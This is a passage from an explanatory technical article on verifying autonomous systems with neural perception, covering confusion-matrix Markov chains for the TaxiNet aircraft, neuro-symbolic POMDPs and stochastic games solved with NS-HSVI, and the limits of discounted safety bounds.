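Păsăreanu and colleagues plot their results, but the published chain is small enough to solve by hand. Within three moves, the aircraft has a 0.9 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway and a 1.7 per cent chance of turning too far. On average, one of the two happens after about 46 moves. The model of the aircraft is coarse, so these figures are a poor guide to how a real one would perform. But they show that a classifier that is right about two times in three can keep an aircraft on course for a while, because later estimates often correct an earlier mistake.

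Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime guard. It uses rules they extracted from the network to detect patterns of neuron activity associated with large errors. If an image triggers a rule, the system takes another image, and it aborts after too many failures in a row. About 82 per cent of the images pass. Among these, the network classifies 76 per cent of headings correctly, up from 70 per cent without the guard, and 66 per cent of positions, up from 62. In the chain, these modest gains nearly double the average number of moves before an error, from 46 to 87, not counting aborts.

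Confidence intervals for the error rates were much harder to include. Within two hours, the program for including them could not get beyond a horizon of three moves. The calculation also leaves out errors that did not occur in the data. For example, the network placed none of the 398 "far left" images on the right, but this shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of that error is below 0.75 per cent.

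The idea of replacing perception with a confusion matrix comes from DEEPDECS (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), which Păsăreanu and colleagues describe as a method for synthesising controllers with safety guarantees. The controller receives only the estimates, so finding its best rules is a POMDP problem. Even in this small taxiing model, a controller without memory chooses one of three actions for each of 15 possible pairs of estimates, which gives about 14 million deterministic candidates.

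### Errors that depend on more than the class

The chain assumes that error probabilities depend only on the aircraft's current class of position or heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues say their analysis requires that the distribution of images not change over time and that the test images be independent samples from it. Even if both conditions hold, the chain can be wrong because it samples a new error at every step.

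Suppose that on one trip in ten, the light makes the network classify every heading as left, while its position errors stay as measured. This is consistent with the heading table, where each true heading yields the estimate "left" at least 10 per cent of the time. On such a trip, the controller turns the aircraft right, then either turns it further right or keeps it going straight towards the edge. The aircraft makes one of the two errors within three moves on about 89 per cent of these trips, or 9 per cent of all trips. The chain gives 2.6 per cent for the same three moves, although the confusion matrix is identical. More test images would not reveal the difference, because the matrix does not record which errors occur together.

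The model similarly assumes that each new image passes the guard with probability 0.82, whatever happened to the last one. But if one image triggers a rule, the next one from the same spot probably will too, so the true probability of an abort may be much higher than the model's.

The chain makes two further simplifications about single images. It treats position errors and heading errors as independent, although glare could cause both at once. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a joint matrix for position and heading would be more precise. The chain also treats every position within a class as equally likely to be misclassified. TaxiNet's distance estimate is off by 1.2 metres on average, so the network is more likely to misclassify an aircraft just inside a class boundary than one in the middle. If the controller tends to hold the aircraft near a boundary, the error rate there matters more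 than the average over the class.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of the problem by measuring a separate set of error rates for each environment condition and building a Markov chain from each set. In the example above, the chain for bad light would show that the aircraft is unsafe in that light. The paper also drops the requirement that the network's output classes match the states of the model. The method requires the engineer to know which conditions matter and to have enough images from each. Within a condition, the chain still draws a new error at each step, so a stain on the lens would need its own condition.

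### Putting the network inside the model

A **neuro-symbolic POMDP** includes the neural network as part of the model. The environment has continuous states, such as exact coordinates. The network assigns each state to one of finitely many classes, and the agent sees only the class. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) introduced this model and a way to solve it.

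The method relies on the shape of the regions into which a network divides its input space. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The points where a first-layer sum equals 0 form a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Between these boundaries the network is a linear function, so the points where two classes have equal scores also lie on lines or planes. The network therefore divides the space into finitely many polyhedra, each with a single class. A program can compute these polyhedra by working backwards through the layers.

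An invented network shows how this helps. Its only input is the distance x to an obstacle, between 0 and 4 metres. It scores "near" as max(0, 2 − x) and "far" as 0.5, so it outputs "near" below 1.5 metres and "far" above. A grid with one-metre cells would put 1.2 and 1.8 metres in the same cell, although the network classifies them differently. Using the network's own regions, which meet at 1.5 metres, avoids this error.

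The current class alone does not determine the next one. If the vehicle drives forward one metre, it will see "near" from any starting distance below 2.5 metres. A planner that looks one step ahead must therefore split the "far" region at 2.5 metres, and one that looks two steps ahead must split it again at 3.5 metres. The method of Yan and colleagues makes these splits automatically and only for the regions that the current belief covers. It assumes that rewards are constant within regions and that movements preserve this structure. Nonlinear movements can break the structure. In their aircraft example, they note that adding horizontal manoeuvres would twist the polyhedra into other shapes.

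A plan has the same value everywhere in a final region, so the program can store plans as in point-based value iteration for finite models, but with one number per region instead of one per state. The best stored plan again gives a lower bound.

In a finite POMDP, a program can compute an upper bound for a new belief by interpolating between beliefs whose upper bounds it knows. With continuous states, the new belief may give probability to positions that none of the stored beliefs include, so the method adds a margin to the upper bound. If a tenth of the probability lies in different places, the margin is at least a tenth of the range between the lowest and highest possible total reward. The algorithm, NS-HSVI, improves both bounds along promising futures until they are close enough at the initial belief.

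### Parking a car and avoiding an aircraft

In the first case study, a car looks for a parking spot in a square area. A network with one hidden layer of 14 neurons takes the car's coordinates and outputs one of 16 cells, dividing the area into 62 polygons. A larger version has 64 cells, four obstacles and 15 neurons. The car receives a reward of 1,000 for every step at the spot, with a discount factor of 0.8 per step.

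The second study concerns two aircraft on a possible collision course. Nine networks, each with 16 hidden neurons, advise the pilot to climb, descend or do neither, and the previous advice determines which network is used. Their inputs are the difference in altitude, the climb rate and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The pilot may ignore the advice. The model assigns a cost of 1,000 to being within 100 feet vertically in the last second, and uses a discount factor of 0.75.

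| Task | Initial belief | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 16 cells, one obstacle | one region | 2,047.9988 | 2,048.0000 | 80 s |
| Parking, 64 cells, four obstacles | three points | 343.5969 | 343.5974 | 1,820 s |
| Parking, 64 cells, four obstacles | one region | 343.5964 | 343.5974 | 2,075 s |
| Aircraft, three actions | four points | −1.2281 | 0 | 228 s |
| Aircraft, three actions | one region | −0.0715 | 0 | 995 s |

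In the parking task, a car that arrives after four moves and stays there earns 1,000 × 0.8⁴/(1 − 0.8) = 2,048, and one that arrives after twelve moves earns 343.6. The bounds therefore show that the strategies are almost exactly optimal. The plans for the 64-cell task with three starting points used about 1.4 million regions in total, so even a network with 15 neurons leads to a large computation.

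An optimal strategy can be unsafe. When the penalty for hitting the obstacle was 1,000, the optimal strategy for the 16-cell task could include a collision. The car did not know which of three points it had started from, so a collision from only one of them counted a third as much, and the reward for parking could outweigh it. When Yan and colleagues raised the penalty to 5,000, all the paths avoided the obstacle. In the 16-cell task, the parking reward also depends on the network's output, so a car just outside the spot earns the reward if the network classifies the car as being in the spot.

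These networks receive coordinates instead of images, so the same position always produces the same class, regardless of light or weather. This makes the analysis exact for the given network, but it leaves out the main cause of TaxiNet's errors. The first parking network has only 282 weights and biases, while perception networks can have millions. Using confusion matrices avoids this limit on size by leaving the network out of the model.

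Limiting a belief to a few exact points is another restriction, because the car might start slightly to one side of all of them. Beliefs spread evenly over a region cover such cases. Yan and colleagues found that values computed for regions were more robust to disturbances but usually took longer to compute. Their method, NS-HSVI, also consistently gave tighter lower bounds than SARSOP did on a finite approximation of the model, but it took longer because operations on polyhedra require a lot of computation.

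### A pedestrian who sees everything

A second agent can represent a person or an opponent whose behaviour the engineer cannot predict. If both agents have partial information, each must form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by giving the second agent full information. The second agent sees the state and everything the first agent sees, so it can work out the first agent's belief. This is a cautious assumption, because a real pedestrian cannot know a car's belief about him.

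At each belief, the program solves a small game in which both agents choose at the same time. The first agent may have to choose at random so that the second agent cannot predict its action. The program then updates the bounds as before.

In one study, a vehicle approaches a pedestrian at the roadside. A network trained on a public video dataset takes his last two positions relative to the vehicle and classifies him as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The vehicle observes this class and its own speed, up to 30 km/h, and can brake, accelerate or hold its speed. The pedestrian moves at 4.5 metres per second, a running pace, and can cross or turn back at any step.

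The network generally classifies a pedestrian who stands still as unlikely to cross. In simulations with a pedestrian who always crosses, the vehicle often avoided him when the network recognised his intention early. In one case where the network recognised it late, Yan and colleagues could not find a strategy that was always safe.

In the other study, a pursuer tries to catch an evader on a 3 by 3 grid by entering its cell. The pursuer's network has 14 hidden neurons and identifies only the cell the pursuer is in. The pursuer receives a reward of 100 for each step in which it catches the evader. These are some of the results, mostly after two hours.

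| Game | Discount | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pursuer, after 15 minutes | 0.7 | 5.07 | 9.18 |
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 5.28 | 6.63 |
| One pursuer | 0.8 | 9.88 | 16.29 |
| One pursuer | 0.9 | 22.39 | 58.91 |
| Two pursuers | 0.7 | 14.13 | 39.94 |
| Pedestrian and vehicle | 0.7 | 620.54 | 666.67 |

Yan and colleagues also trained a less accurate network for the pursuer. It is about as complex as the better one, dividing the area into 50 polyhedra rather than 48. In one simulation, the pursuer started in the middle cell, but the network misclassified its position as a corner cell. The pursuer considers only moves that make sense from the cell it believes it is in, so it never searched some parts of the grid. The evader knew this and hid there. The network makes the same error every time the pursuer returns to the same spot, so the evader can plan around it. A model that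 used a confusion matrix would treat the error as random, so it might not recur.

### What discounting leaves unproved

Both kinds of neuro-symbolic model use discounted rewards, and their convergence proofs depend on the discount. The undiscounted problem is already undecidable for finite POMDPs, so it cannot be easier with continuous states. The results are sound bounds on a discounted total, but an engineer who wants the safe reachability probability still has to work out what that total implies about it.

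In the pursuit game with a discount of 0.7, one guaranteed capture after eight steps is worth 5.8, the same as a capture at the first step with probability 0.058. The value alone therefore does not show whether the pursuer almost always succeeds or almost always fails. A follow-up paper, *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception* (2024), gives bounds of 5.07 and 6.07 for a variant of this game and concludes only that the pursuer can eventually catch the evader with positive probability.

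The pedestrian study shows the same problem for safety. Its stated reward is −200 for a crash and 0 otherwise, which does not fit the positive bounds in the table. The bounds do fit a reward of 200 for every step without a crash, since 200/(1 − 0.7) = 666.67. On that reading, the upper bound is the value of never crashing, and the strategy's value is at most 46.1 lower. But a certain crash at the eighth step would lower the value by only 666.67 × 0.7⁸ = 38.4, even if the vehicle earned nothing afterwards. A step lasts about 0.3 seconds, so the lower bound does not rule out a certain crash about 2.4 seconds into the encounter.

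Suppose the two aircraft could have a near miss only at the 19th step, and it would last one step. A certain near miss would add 1,000 × 0.75¹⁹ = 4.2 to the expected cost, so the bound of 1.23 for four starting points would still allow a near miss with probability 0.29. The simulated paths are better evidence of safety here, since they avoid the collision zone from all four starting points.

A discount closer to 1 gives later crashes more weight but makes the bounds converge more slowly. In the table, the gap between the bounds after two hours with one pursuer is 1.4 at a discount of 0.7, 6.4 at 0.8 and 36.5 at 0.9.

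An engineer can still use the computed strategy without the discounted value. From a few exact starting points, the vehicle can reach only finitely many states in k steps, because each action has finitely many outcomes. With the strategy fixed, a program can compute the undiscounted probability of reaching the goal safely within k steps. In the games, it would minimise this probability over the second agent's choices. Because it comes from a single strategy, the result is a sound lower bound on the safe reachability probability for those starting points and that network.
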